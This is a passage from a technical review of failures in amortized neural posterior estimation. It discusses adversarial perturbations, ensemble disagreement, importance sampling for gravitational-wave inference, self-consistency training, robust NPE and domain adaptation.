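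### Why checks on the posterior can miss the failure

A more traditional approach is to check the posterior itself, but Schmitt and colleagues object that a posterior from a misspecified model may "erroneously look legitimate". In the first Gaussian example, a posterior can be 2.5 standard deviations from the right place and still have exactly the right width and a plausible value of θ at its centre, so the error can't be seen without the exact posterior for comparison.

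A posterior predictive check draws parameters from the posterior, simulates new data from them, and compares these with the observed data. But it tests the simulator and the network together. In the Gaussian example, simulated values of s would be near 1 for every θ, so the check would fail even with the exact posterior. We could tell from the failure that the simulator was wrong, but not whether the network had also made an error.

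Such a check can also pass when the network's estimate is far from the exact posterior. If a few fast guesses in reaction-time data have pulled the exact posterior towards a small t₀, a network that ignores those guesses could reproduce the other 90% of responses better than the exact posterior does. A check based on typical responses would then favor the network.

### Disagreement as an alarm

If separately trained networks go wrong in different ways, their disagreement can serve as a warning. *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni, 2025) trained five networks on 10,000 simulations, each with ten data points scattered around a constant θ with a standard deviation of 0.01. It then tested them on data with a bump added in the middle of the sequence. The exact posterior depends only on the average of the ten points, so the shape of the bump is irrelevant,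 just as s was earlier.

On data like the training data, the KL divergence between any two of the networks' posteriors was at most about 0.07 nats. For Gaussians of equal width, that corresponds to a shift of 0.37 posterior standard deviations. The five posteriors differed much more on the data with a bump. Alvey and colleagues propose subtracting the divergence on simulated data from the divergence on the real observation, and treating a large positive difference as a warning.

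This method needs no special loss and works for a single observation. If two networks disagree strongly, at least one of them must be far from the exact posterior. As with PFNs, agreement does not rule out a shared error. The networks must also agree closely on ordinary data, or differences left over from training could hide the signal.

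## Adversarial search for observations that break the posterior

An adversarial search uses an optimizer to find the small change to the data that does the most damage, whereas Cannon et al. and Schmitt et al. chose their changes in advance. Such searches are best known from image classification, where a barely noticeable change can make a network mislabel an image. *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference* (Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke, 2023) applied one to NPE networks.

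### The search

For an ordinary observation x, the search looks for the perturbation δ that moves the network's posterior furthest:

δ* = argmax KL(q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the summed squared changes to all the numbers in the observation, and the budget ε is the maximum length allowed. The optimizer takes 200 gradient steps and shortens δ whenever its length exceeds ε. The network's weights stay fixed and the optimizer does all the searching, so a successful attack is no evidence that the network itself steers towards such inputs.

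Gloeckler and colleagues set six budgets for each task, from 0.1 to 2 times the average standard deviation of the simulated data. They chose tasks with many measurements per observation, which might make attacks easier. The table gives the smallest and largest budgets in the units of the data.

| Task | Unknown parameters | Observation | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian model | 10 | 10 numbers | 0.11 | 2.13 |
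| Epidemic (SIR) | 2 | Infections at 50 times | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Predators and prey | 4 | Both populations at 50 times | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Neuron (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 7 | Voltage at 200 times | 1.83 | 36.54 |
| Handwritten digits | 3 | Image of 784 pixels | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Epidemic on a grid | 2 | 900 cells | 0.02 | 0.45 |

These budgets can be compared with the simulators' noise. The digit simulator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each of 784 pixels, so the noise has a typical length of 0.05 × 28 = 1.4. Even the largest perturbation is only about a third as long. In the neuron task, the noise also has a length of about 1.4, but even the smallest perturbation is longer than the noise. A change that looks tiny on a plot of the voltage can still be large relative to the simulator's noise.

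### How far the posteriors moved

For each task, they trained a normalizing flow on 100,000 simulations and attacked 10,000 new observations. As a control, they perturbed each observation by the same length in a random direction. The attack moved the posterior more than the random perturbation did on every task and at every budget. On all tasks except the linear Gaussian one, the KL divergences differed by several orders of magnitude.

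Geometry explains part of this difference. Suppose the network is sensitive to only one direction among the 784 dimensions of an image. A random perturbation typically has 1/28 of its length in that direction. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the length, so a random perturbation has on average 1/784 of the effect of an attack of the same length along that direction. Ordinary noise will therefore rarely come close to the worst case, even when it is longer than the attack.

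Coverage of the true parameters fell as the perturbation budget grew, and the posteriors became overconfident around wrong values. Random perturbations did much less harm. Data simulated from the attacked posteriors matched neither the original observation nor the perturbed one. In one neuron example, the original recording had a single spike, but simulations from the attacked posterior had two.

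They then turned to a model used in neuroscience research. It describes a circuit of three neurons in the crab *Cancer borealis* and has 31 unknown parameters. The data are three voltage traces of 800 points each. They ran 8 million simulations and kept the 750,000 that were physiologically plausible. The trained network's simulations closely matched clean recordings but no longer did after an attack, and its posteriors were overconfident.

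### Fragility and legitimate sensitivity

A large change in the network's posterior does not prove that the network is wrong, because the exact posterior also changes with the observation. For the instrument with prior N(0, 1) and noise variance 1, changing the reading by δ changes the exact posterior by δ²/4 nats. With noise variance 0.01, the change is about 50δ² nats, because a precise instrument justifies a narrow posterior that follows the reading closely. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) reviews results showing that, under suitable conditions, small changes in the likelihood change the exact posterior at most in proportion. However, the constant of proportionality can be large.

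An adversary can also steer exact inference. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes an attack that removes or duplicates data points in a Bayesian linear regression to push one coefficient towards zero. Manipulating 20% of the points was enough to make the posterior overlap heavily with the attacker's target.

Coverage is as ambiguous here as it is with a wrong simulator, but the predictive fit is more informative. In the neuron example, the original parameters still reproduce the perturbed trace with an error of at most 36.5, the perturbation budget. A trace with a second spike of around 100 millivolts, lasting several time points, would miss by far more. The exact posterior would therefore give the original parameters much higher density, so the error must come from the network.

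Gloeckler and colleagues made the direct comparison on four tasks, using the analytic posterior for the linear Gaussian model and MCMC for the other three. They took 100 pairs of clean and perturbed observations per task and measured the distance between the network's posterior and the reference. The two agreed fairly well on clean data, and the distance increased significantly on perturbed data. The tasks differed in an instructive way:

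- For the handwritten digits, the exact posterior hardly moved but the network's moved a lot. The predator–prey model gave a similar result.
- For the epidemic, the exact posterior moved substantially too. One perturbed series showed infections rising again after they had almost died out, which the simulator cannot produce. The network's posteriors for such data looked arbitrary.
- For the linear Gaussian model, the exact posterior has a calculable worst case. Networks trained on 1,000 simulations could be far more sensitive than that, but with 100,000 simulations most were close to it.

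The digits give the clearest evidence of an amortization failure near ordinary data, while in the linear Gaussian task most of the remaining sensitivity was legitimate.

### A penalty on sensitivity

For a small perturbation, the KL divergence is approximately

KL(q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀ I(x) δ

where I(x) is the Fisher information matrix, the average of g gᵀ over the network's posterior, and g is the gradient of log q(θ | x) with respect to the data. Its largest eigenvalue measures sensitivity in the worst direction. That eigenvalue is expensive to compute, so Gloeckler and colleagues penalize the matrix's trace, which is never smaller:

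L = E[−log q(θ | x) + β tr I(x)]

Training with 100,000 simulations took 250 seconds with this penalty, compared with 60 seconds for ordinary NPE. Two defences that generate attacks during training took 770 and 2,790 seconds.

The penalty changes what the network learns, even with unlimited data. For the instrument with noise variance 1, suppose the network outputs a Gaussian with mean wx and variance s². Then tr I(x) = w²/s², and minimizing the penalized loss gives

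w = 1 / (2 + 2β), s² = 1 − w

With β = 0, this is the exact posterior, N(x/2, 1/2). With β = 1, it is N(x/4, 3/4), which is wider and has a mean halfway back to the prior mean. The same perturbation now changes the output by a sixth as many nats. The network is also underconfident, because it reports a variance of 0.75 when the average squared error of its mean is 0.625. As β grows, the output approaches the prior, so the penalty makes the network more robust but introduces an error whose direction we know in advance.

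The experiments agree with this calculation. Penalized networks were usually underconfident on clean data, and their posteriors often still covered the true parameters under fairly strong attacks. Intermediate values of β made the networks much more robust with only a small loss of accuracy, though Gloeckler and colleagues had to choose β by hand for each task. In the crab model, simulations from the penalized posterior matched both the clean and the attacked recordings.

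### Worst-case bounds and robust training

If training makes the average error small, can an error near an ordinary observation still be large? Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl (2023), in *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust*, derived an upper limit. They measure error by the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For an observation x̃ with n numbers, the error is at most

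(L + C) r + 2e / (V a)

Here e is the average error on simulated data, a is the density of x̃ under the simulator, and V is the volume of a ball of radius r around x̃. L and C limit how fast the network's posterior and the exact posterior, respectively, change with the data. If the ball has enough probability, the error must be small somewhere inside it, or the average would exceed e. Moving from that point to x̃ adds at most (L + C) r to the error. For an attack, one more term accounts for how much the exact posterior moves.

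Choosing the best radius makes the limit shrink as e^(1/(n+1)). With n = 50 measurements, halving the limit requires an average error e about 2 × 10¹⁵ times smaller. The limit also becomes weak as *a* approaches zero, and Altekrüger and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always practical. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the successful attacks, despite the paper's title.

Later work has mostly changed the training or the statistical method instead of attacking more networks. In *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) minimize the worst loss over all distributions within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the training data. This consistently improved coverage and calibration when simulations were scarce. The method is meant to reduce overfitting, so we cannot infer from this result how the networks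 would respond to the attack by Gloeckler and colleagues.

*Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) distinguishes adversaries who corrupt a fraction of the data points from those who shift every point slightly. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) proves that outliers can have unlimited influence on the posterior from neural likelihood estimation, even though that method runs MCMC for each observation. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* adjusts the summaries of each new observation before passing them to the trained network, which stays unchanged.

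### Perturbations that an instrument could produce

The success rate of an attack does not measure how often such inputs occur in real data, because an optimizer constructs them. Horowitz and Melchior (2022), in *Plausible Adversarial Attacks on Direct Parameter Inference Models in Astrophysics*, looked for a more realistic perturbation. Their network estimates the amount of matter in the universe, and how strongly it clumps, from simulated maps of dark matter. They tried a standard attack, then a distortion that depends smoothly on the local density, as a miscalibrated detector might produce, and scaled both to the same overall size.

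The attack changed the network's posterior by 1.05 nats on average, and the distortion changed it by 0.98. The power spectrum, the usual summary of such maps, changed by less than 0.1%. The two altered posteriors were also closer to each other than to the original, so this network may be easily moved in a particular direction. But Horowitz and Melchior tuned the distortion by hand until it had a large effect, so they showed that a plausible fault could be this harmful without showing that such faults are common. They also had no exact posterior for comparison, and the power spectrum leaves out information that the exact posterior would use.

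Some networks resist small attacks. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) report in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* that they could barely change the output of their network, DINGO, without significantly changing the data. They credit its noisy training data and its first layer, which is initialized with the main components of clean signals and so filters out most other patterns.

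They then reversed the search. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the data for 400 steps until a version of the network returned almost the same posterior as for GW150914, a real gravitational-wave event. The resulting data were visibly different from the real recording. Likelihood-based importance sampling exposed the failure, because its efficiency was 1.48% on the real data but only 0.006% on the fake data. A network can therefore be stable under small changes to its input and still return the same posterior for datasets whose correct posteriors differ.

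### Transfer between networks

If a perturbation made for one network also misleads another, the two probably share a cause of error. Such transfer is common among image classifiers. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that two models share a significant fraction of the directions in which they are vulnerable.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether observations perturbed to mislead one NPE network also mislead another. Gloeckler and colleagues came closest. They attacked five types of density estimator on the epidemic task and compared the parameters that had generated the most vulnerable observations. These parameters largely differed between types, with some overlap between similar types, and some were in regions with plenty of training data. They concluded that the attacks exploit weaknesses specific to each network.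 However, they did not give one network's perturbed observations to another, and two networks could share a weakness even if their most vulnerable observations differ.

In their test, averaging ten separately trained flows barely improved robustness. If the ten agree on the clean observation and an attack leaves one of them unchanged, the average keeps at least a tenth of its original density everywhere, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats. A larger divergence requires a perturbation that changes the output of all ten networks. Even that would not show that an attack on one network transfers to the others, because the optimizer had access to all ten and could have combined a separate perturbation for each.

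In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks on one model transfer to prior-data fitted networks. They altered rows of data to make a model miss positive cases, then gave the same rows to other models. The table shows the percentage of positive cases that TabPFNv2 and TabICL still identified. VIME and RLN are ordinary neural networks trained directly on each dataset.

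| Model the rows were made to fool | TabPFNv2, credit data | TabICL, credit data | TabPFNv2, phishing data | TabICL, phishing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered rows) | 59.6 | 59.6 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 9.2 | 22.7 | 25.4 | 67.2 |
| TabICL | 26.0 | 10.1 | 67.9 | 20.3 |
| VIME | 9.9 | 8.8 | 90.0 | 69.1 |
| RLN | 19.9 | 22.6 | 63.0 | 17.5 |

Attacks transfer between the two amortized networks, though with less effect than on the network they were made for. But rows made to fool VIME did as much damage on the credit data as direct attacks, so the shared weakness is not specific to amortized inference. It may come from the dataset, or from features that many models rely on. Some of the change in predictions could also be correct, since Djilani and colleagues did not compute the exact Bayesian prediction for the altered rows. But another network, STG, still identified 65% of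 positive cases in the credit rows made to fool TabPFNv2, compared with 66% in unaltered rows, which suggests that correct changes are not the whole explanation.

A comparable test for NPE would train many networks that differ only in their random seeds, attack one, and compare how far the others' estimates shift with how far the exact posterior shifts. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) used a similar design for image classifiers, with 102 separately trained copies of one architecture, two for creating the attacks and 100 for testing them. NPE networks for small simulators train in minutes, so training many of them should be practical. The comparison with the exact posterior would be essential because accurate networks' estimates should all shift together whenever the exact posterior does.

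## Real data: failures in applications and what corrections reveal

The parameters behind real data are usually unknown, so a study of real data needs a substitute for the true values. If the likelihood is available, MCMC or a similar sampler can supply the nominal posterior. Otherwise, researchers usually corrupt simulated data whose parameters they know, but this does not separate the network's error from the model's.

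### Reweighting a network's samples

Gravitational-wave astronomy allows the cleaner comparison on dozens of real observations. When two black holes merge, detectors record a short signal buried in noise. About fifteen parameters describe the pair, including their masses, spins, distance and sky position. Physicists can simulate the signal for any parameter values, and they assume the noise is Gaussian with a known spectrum. They can therefore compute the likelihood by subtracting the simulated signal from the data and calculating how probable the remainder is as noise. Standard samplers repeat this calculation millions of times, which takes hours to days per event.

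DINGO, the network that small attacks barely affected, produces samples within seconds to a minute. Dax and colleagues, in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, correct these samples by importance sampling, as Ko and Domke did, with the weights

wᵢ = p(d | θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ | d)

Here d is the recorded data. The efficiency, (Σ wᵢ)² / (n Σ wᵢ²), is the effective sample size after weighting, divided by n.

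Suppose the true posterior is Gaussian and the network's posterior has the same shape but is centred k standard deviations away. With many samples, the efficiency is then exp(−k²), which is 37% for one standard deviation, 1.8% for two and 0.01% for three. Small errors in separate parameters also add up. If fifteen independent parameters are each off by 0.4 standard deviations, the efficiency is 9%, although a plot of any single parameter would look nearly right.

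Dax and colleagues compared DINGO with MCMC on two real events. For the harder one, GW151012, the average divergence between the two posteriors was 0.009 nats per parameter, with a maximum of 0.053 nats for the chirp mass, a combination of the two masses. After reweighting, the average fell to 0.0007 nats and the maximum to 0.0022. A second standard sampler differed from MCMC by 0.0011 nats on average, slightly more than the reweighted network did.

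Across 42 real events, the median efficiency was 10.9% with one signal model and 4.4% with another that takes more computation. A few events had far lower efficiencies. GW200129 had 0.1% and 0.4% with the two models. Its recording contains a glitch, a burst of non-Gaussian detector noise, and both signal models may describe its strongly wobbling orbit poorly. GW200322, which may be just a noise fluctuation, had an efficiency of 0.1% or less. On a stretch of data with a glitch and no signal, the efficiency was about 0.001%.

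DINGO also often returned the prior for one parameter on ordinary data, the phase of the wave at a reference frequency, much as with the unlearned parameters that Olischläger and colleagues studied. The data usually determine the phase tightly once the other parameters are fixed, so returning the prior greatly reduced the efficiency, although the estimates of the other parameters did not seem to get worse. Dax and colleagues solved the problem by computing the phase from the likelihood instead.

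Later work suggests that glitches explain only a small part of the typical loss of efficiency. *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (Kofler, Dax and colleagues, 2025) reports a median efficiency of 4.2% on 48 real events for a transformer version of DINGO. Leaving out events with suspected problems in the signal or noise model raised the median only to 5.2%. On simulated signals, the median fell from 26.9% with one detector to 3.3% with three, because more detectors make the posterior narrower and harder to learn. The paper also mentions a mistake in the likelihood used for the 2022 study, which probably lowered that study's efficiencies by making an error in the reference look like network error.

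To test the effect of real noise, Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues (2026), in *BilbyFlow*, added simulated signals to artificial Gaussian noise and to real recordings that contain no known signal. The efficiencies were very similar in both, with a median of 1.49% in Gaussian noise. No single property of the source clearly predicted low efficiency, which they interpret as a sign that the network is under-trained everywhere rather than failing in one region. On 38 real events the median was higher, at 7%, probably because detectors tend to pick up signals that the network handles well.

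In the work by Kofler and colleagues, events that were difficult for one network tended to be difficult for the other two, so the difficulty depends partly on the event, not only on chance variation in one training run. Efficiency doesn't show the direction of an error, however, so we can't tell from it whether the networks were wrong in the same direction.

### Noise that drifts away from the training data

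Detector noise changes over months, which created a natural experiment on the cause of failures. DINGO receives an estimate of the current noise spectrum with each recording, so when the spectrum changes, the network may receive one unlike those in its training data, but the change does not make the model wrong.

Wildberger, Dax and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to noise distribution shifts in flow-based gravitational-wave inference*, trained three networks for an observing run that lasted about a year. They trained the first on noise spectra from only the first four days and the second on spectra from the whole run. They trained the third on artificial spectra based on the previous run and a single early spectrum from the new one, and deliberately made these more varied than they expected the real spectra to be. They used reweighted samples from the whole-run network as a reference in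 place of the exact posterior. The table gives average divergences from that reference in thousandths of a nat.

| Training spectra | Simulated signals | 36 real events | Event GW200224 | Efficiency for GW200224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four days | 19.1 | 2.7 | 14.5 | 9.5% |
| Whole run | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 49.5% |
| Artificial | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 36.0% |

The four-day network was trained on far fewer spectra, but it was as accurate as the others at the start of the run and got worse as the noise drifted. The physical model and the data were the same for all three networks, so the extra error must come from amortization. Broader training removed most of this error without using any spectra from later in the run.

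The averages exclude GW190517, for which all three networks had divergences between 14 and 25. Noise drift cannot be the main cause, because the whole-run network did no better than the four-day one.

Wildberger and colleagues used a simpler signal model than the study of 42 events, and with it the whole-run network reached an efficiency of 27.4% on GW200129, the event with the glitch and the wobbling orbit. High efficiency means that the network's estimate is close to the posterior under the assumed signal model, but that model can still describe the event poorly.

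### Where reweighting stops working

Reweighting can only redistribute probability among the samples the network provides. *Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning* (2025) describes a test in which a network trained on unlensed signals analysed a simulated signal distorted by a gravitational lens. The sampling efficiency fell to about 0.0001%, and the effective number of samples was 1. The network's posterior and its reweighted version peaked at different values, and neither agreed with the result from Bilby, a standard inference package. Efficiency did not drop in every case, since weak lensing or a faint signal may hardly bias the parameters.

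That failure was easy to notice, but a missed peak in the posterior may not be. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that for reweighted estimates to converge, the network's distribution must cover everywhere the posterior has probability. If the posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks and the network has found only one, all its samples come from that peak. Their weights are nearly equal, so the efficiency is close to 100% even though half the posterior probability is missing.

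Dax and colleagues expect the NPE loss to prevent such omissions, but it discourages them only on data like those in training.

The average weight provides a partial check, because it estimates p(d) and comes out too low if the network misses part of the posterior. Missing half of the posterior would lower log p(d) by 0.69. For the two events with a standard sampler's estimate as a reference, the network's estimates of log p(d) were only 0.09 and 0.15 lower, roughly one standard error. A second calculation for GW151012, starting from the standard sampler's output, agreed with the network's value to within 0.01.

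Astronomers already use low efficiency as a signal to switch methods. *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters* (2026) uses DINGO for most events and switches to nested sampling, a slower per-instance method, when too few effective samples remain. This usually happens because of glitches or low masses.

Even perfect reweighting recovers only the nominal posterior, so any error in the noise model remains. Pinchbeck and colleagues found that reweighted posteriors were slightly overconfident in the tails for signals in real noise, and they blame the assumption of Gaussian noise. The evidence for this is thin, because their results for Gaussian noise also deviate in the tails and the posteriors in this test averaged only 15 effective samples.

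### Training on real data with Bayes' rule

The weights can also serve as a training signal. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

p(x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(θ | x)

The marginal likelihood p(x) equals the prior times the likelihood divided by the posterior. Since p(x) does not depend on θ, this ratio must have the same value for every θ, which is the self-consistency identity. If we replace the posterior with the network's q(θ | x), the ratio becomes the importance weight, which varies with θ whenever the network is wrong.

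Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, add a penalty for this variation to the NPE loss:

C = Var[log p(x* | θ) + log p(θ) − log q(θ | x*)], where θ ~ q(θ | x*)

Suppose the ratio equals some constant A wherever the posterior density is positive. Then q(θ | x*) = p(x* | θ) p(θ) / A. Integrating both sides over θ gives 1 = p(x*) / A, so A = p(x*) and q is the exact posterior. Computing the penalty doesn't require the true parameter, so x* can be a real observation.

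The earlier instrument with prior N(0, 1) and noise variance 1 shows how strong this signal is. For a reading of 10, the network with the flat mean returned N(2, 1/2) instead of N(5, 1/2). The logarithm of the weight is then

−(10 − θ)²/2 − θ²/2 + (θ − 2)² + constant = 6θ + constant

The network's variance for θ is 1/2, so the penalty is 36 × 1/2 = 18. With the correct mean of 5, the terms in θ cancel and the penalty is zero. All readings beyond 10 together contributed about 10⁻¹¹ nats to the ordinary loss, but with the penalty, including even one such reading among the real data strongly pushes training to correct the error.

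Mishra and colleagues first tested the method on a similar Gaussian problem with ten parameters. The training set had 1,024 simulations centred on 0, plus 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3. For observations centred on 2 or more, ordinary NPE failed, with its posterior shrinking to almost zero width. With the penalty, the network stayed close to the exact posterior for observations as far out as 11. This is a favourable test because the exact posterior mean is a linear function of the data, so a network that learns it near 3 can extrapolate. When the unlabelled data had the same centre as the simulations, the improvement largely disappeared.

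A test on real data used air passenger numbers between 15 European countries and the United States from 2004 to 2019. The model predicts each year's change in passenger numbers from the previous change, household debt and national income. Stan, a widely used MCMC program, computed the nominal posterior for each country. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the neural estimate and this posterior for different numbers of countries whose unlabelled data were used in training.

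| Parameter | Ordinary NPE | 4 countries | 8 countries | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the previous change | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Logarithm of the noise level | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.170 | 0.011 |

Ordinary NPE was badly wrong. Its average distance for the effect of the previous change was nearly as large as the prior standard deviation of 0.2. It was trained on only 1,024 simulations, so some of this error may be due more to the small training set than to unusual data.

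The results in the column for all 15 countries are less impressive than they look, because the network had trained on every dataset in the test. A rough estimate for the other seven countries can be made from the column for eight, assuming those eight fit as well as they do in the last column. The seven then have an average distance of about 0.35 for the noise level, which is no better than ordinary NPE's overall average. The same calculation gives about 0.11 for the effect of the previous change, a clear improvement on 0.161. How well the network generalizes to new countries therefore seems to depend on the parameter.

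The method targets the nominal posterior and needs a likelihood. If a second network has to learn the likelihood, the penalty alone is not enough, because a posterior equal to the prior and a likelihood that ignores θ would satisfy it perfectly. In the Gaussian test, a learned likelihood still helped when combined with the ordinary losses, but it left larger errors, especially in the width of the posterior. Like reweighting, the penalty uses samples from the network, so a peak that the network misses may contribute almost nothing to it.

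Siahkoohi and colleagues developed a method for seismic imaging that also aims at the nominal posterior. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* that it corrects the normalizing flow's starting distribution for a particular observation. This correction loses some of the speed of amortization.

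### Replacing strange summaries

If the model is wrong, a user may not want the nominal posterior at all. Robust NPE, which Ward and colleagues proposed, tries to recover the true parameter by repairing the data before the network receives them. It treats the observed summaries y as a corrupted version of summaries x that the simulator could have produced:

p(θ | y) = ∫ p(θ | x) p(x | y) dx

An ordinary NPE network supplies p(θ | x). The other factor, p(x | y), is the distribution of clean summaries given the observed ones. It combines a separate normalizing flow, which learns which summaries the simulator tends to produce, with an error model in which each observed summary is equally likely to be nearly right or wrong. A nearly right summary has Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.01, and a wrong one has Cauchy error with scale 0.25, both in units of the summary's standard deviation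 across simulations. The Cauchy distribution's long tails allow for very large errors.

MCMC draws clean summaries that fit both ingredients. The NPE network returns a posterior for each one, and averaging these posteriors gives the final answer. MCMC also estimates how likely each summary is to be wrong, which can help the user find the fault in the simulator.

In one test, the simulator draws 100 values with variance 1, but the real values have variance 2. The observed variance is about seven standard deviations above the typical simulated one. Robust NPE identified the variance as the problem, and its posterior for the mean was close to the one the true process implies, while ordinary NPE gave a narrow posterior far from it.

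Ward and colleagues ran four such tests, each with 1,000 corrupted datasets and known parameters. Robust NPE consistently had better coverage than ordinary NPE and tended to give the true parameters a higher density. In one epidemic example, where 5% of weekend cases appeared in Monday's figures, its posterior was much narrower than that of ordinary NPE, so the improvement doesn't come simply from widening the posterior.

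These tests also trace the error to how the density estimator extrapolated beyond its training summaries. Ward and colleagues chose the summaries by hand, so there was no summary network that could fail. The estimator was a standard one, trained on ordinary simulations, and it gave good answers once its input resembled the training summaries.

Discarding a strange value can also remove information. Ignoring a very fast reaction time improves the estimate of the person's delay t₀ if the response was a guess, but worsens it if the person really is that fast.

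The preconditioned version by Kelly, Frazier and colleagues combines robust NPE with extra training weight for simulations close to the observation. Robust NPE's error model moves the target from the nominal posterior towards the true parameter. Unlike the weighting, it also covers cases where the simulator cannot produce the observed summaries.

### Making real and simulated summaries match

When a network learns the summaries, another option is to train it so that real and simulated data have similar ones. This is called domain adaptation. It adds a term to the NPE loss:

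L = E[−log q(θ | s(x))] + λ D(s(x), s(x*))

Here s is the summary network, x* is real data, and D measures the distance between the two sets of summaries. Huang and colleagues (2023) used the MMD as D in a method for single observations, and Elsemüller and colleagues tested an amortized version of it. They also tried a second version in which a classifier learns to tell real summaries from simulated ones while the summary network is trained to make them indistinguishable.

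In their larger experiment, Elsemüller and colleagues restored blurred images of handwritten digits. They trained the networks on 50,000 simulated pairs of sharp and blurred MNIST digits, with the sharp originals as the ground truth. To create a prior shift, they used digits from USPS, a separate collection with smaller margins. The other three tests changed the camera or damaged the image. The table shows the normalized error. For the two forms of domain adaptation, it gives the best result from three values of λ.

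| Method | Digits from USPS | More blur | 10% of pixels turned black or white | Two rows turned black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NPE | 0.252 | 0.169 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| NPE with noise added in training | 0.312 | 0.186 | 0.176 | 0.202 |
| Domain adaptation, MMD | 0.312 | 0.134 | 0.253 | 0.175 |
| Domain adaptation, classifier | 0.342 | 0.109 | 0.207 | 0.173 |

Domain adaptation reduced the error in all three tests with a wrong camera or damaged images. It increased the error on the USPS digits, even though the summaries matched much more closely than before.

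An extreme case shows why. Suppose the simulated parameters average 0, the real ones average 3, and domain adaptation succeeds perfectly. The real and simulated summaries then have the same distribution, and so do the posteriors that the network computes from them. The posterior means therefore average 0 on the real data, as they do on the simulated data, so the estimates are too low by 3 on average. Every network successfully trained in this way will be wrong in the same direction, towards the prior.

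Too much weight on D can make the summaries useless, because even a constant summary, which carries no information about the data, would match perfectly. With λ = 1, the MMD version removed almost all of the distance between real and simulated summaries, but its error was at least 0.32 in every test.

Elsemüller and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with a two-dimensional Gaussian and included the exact nominal posterior for comparison. When they replaced some data points with atypical values, both forms of domain adaptation came closer to the true parameters than the exact posterior did, and their uncertainty was better calibrated. These results would count as failures if judged by their distance from the nominal posterior.

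Under a prior shift, the exact posterior did much better than any of the networks, and the two adapted networks did especially poorly. Huang and colleagues had suggested that their method could handle a shift in the prior mean, but they tested only one observation, and Elsemüller and colleagues could not reproduce the result across many observations. Mishra and colleagues later compared domain adaptation with self-consistency training under a prior shift, using the exact posterior as the reference. The adapted networks got worse as the shift grew, while the self-consistent one stayed accurate.

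### Which part of the system fails

The corrections change different parts of the system and have different targets, so they have to be compared with care.

| Correction | What it changes | Target | Needs a likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Weights on the network's samples | Nominal posterior | Yes |
| Self-consistency training | Both networks, using real data | Nominal posterior | Yes, though it can be a learned one |
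| Siahkoohi and colleagues | The flow's starting distribution | Nominal posterior | Yes |
| Robust NPE | The summaries given to the network | True parameter | No |
| Preconditioned robust NPE | The summaries and the weighting of simulations | True parameter | No |
| Domain adaptation | Mainly the summary network | True parameter | No |

The density estimator is responsible for the clearest failures. With hand-chosen summaries, it is the only network involved, and Ward and colleagues obtained good answers just by changing its input. Prior shifts also implicate the density estimator. Elsemüller and colleagues explain that matching the summaries cannot solve the problem because the density estimator would have to adapt as well. A prior shift moves the parameters themselves, so an accurate summary should be unusual, and the estimator has to handle it correctly.

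The summary network matters most when the data contain noise or contamination that the simulator lacks. Domain adaptation can help in these cases because the summary network determines whether those features reach the density estimator, as it did in the Gaussian experiments by Schmitt and colleagues. The summary network may also lose information from ordinary data. DINGO's trouble with the phase could be an example, although Dax and colleagues did not determine which part of the network caused it.

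When exact inference also gives a wrong answer, the error comes from the model. The overconfident tails in real detector noise may be such a case, and the contaminated Gaussian data certainly are, since the adapted networks came closer to the truth than the exact posterior did. Neither importance sampling nor self-consistency training can repair this kind of error, because both would reproduce it even if they worked perfectly.

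Whether a failure comes from the summary network or the density estimator is less certain than whether it comes from the networks or the model. Self-consistency training and domain adaptation usually train both networks together, so an improvement could come from either. A cleaner experiment would freeze one and retrain the other on the same unusual data.

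## Patterns in the errors

Most of the experiments so far measured the size of the errors, and few recorded their direction. The evidence is mixed on whether the direction is predictable.

Cannon and colleagues could not predict how networks with different random seeds would go wrong, and Hülskamp and colleagues found that separately trained PFNs keep disagreeing about a small share of inputs. Even among datasets outside the training range or with shifted test data, two full-size PFNs chose different labels for only 2.2% of rows in the median dataset. They may still share errors on the rows where they agree.

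### Acting on a broader prior

Some of the clearest evidence for a pattern comes from transformers that solve small regression problems. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight numbers, and

y = w · x + noise

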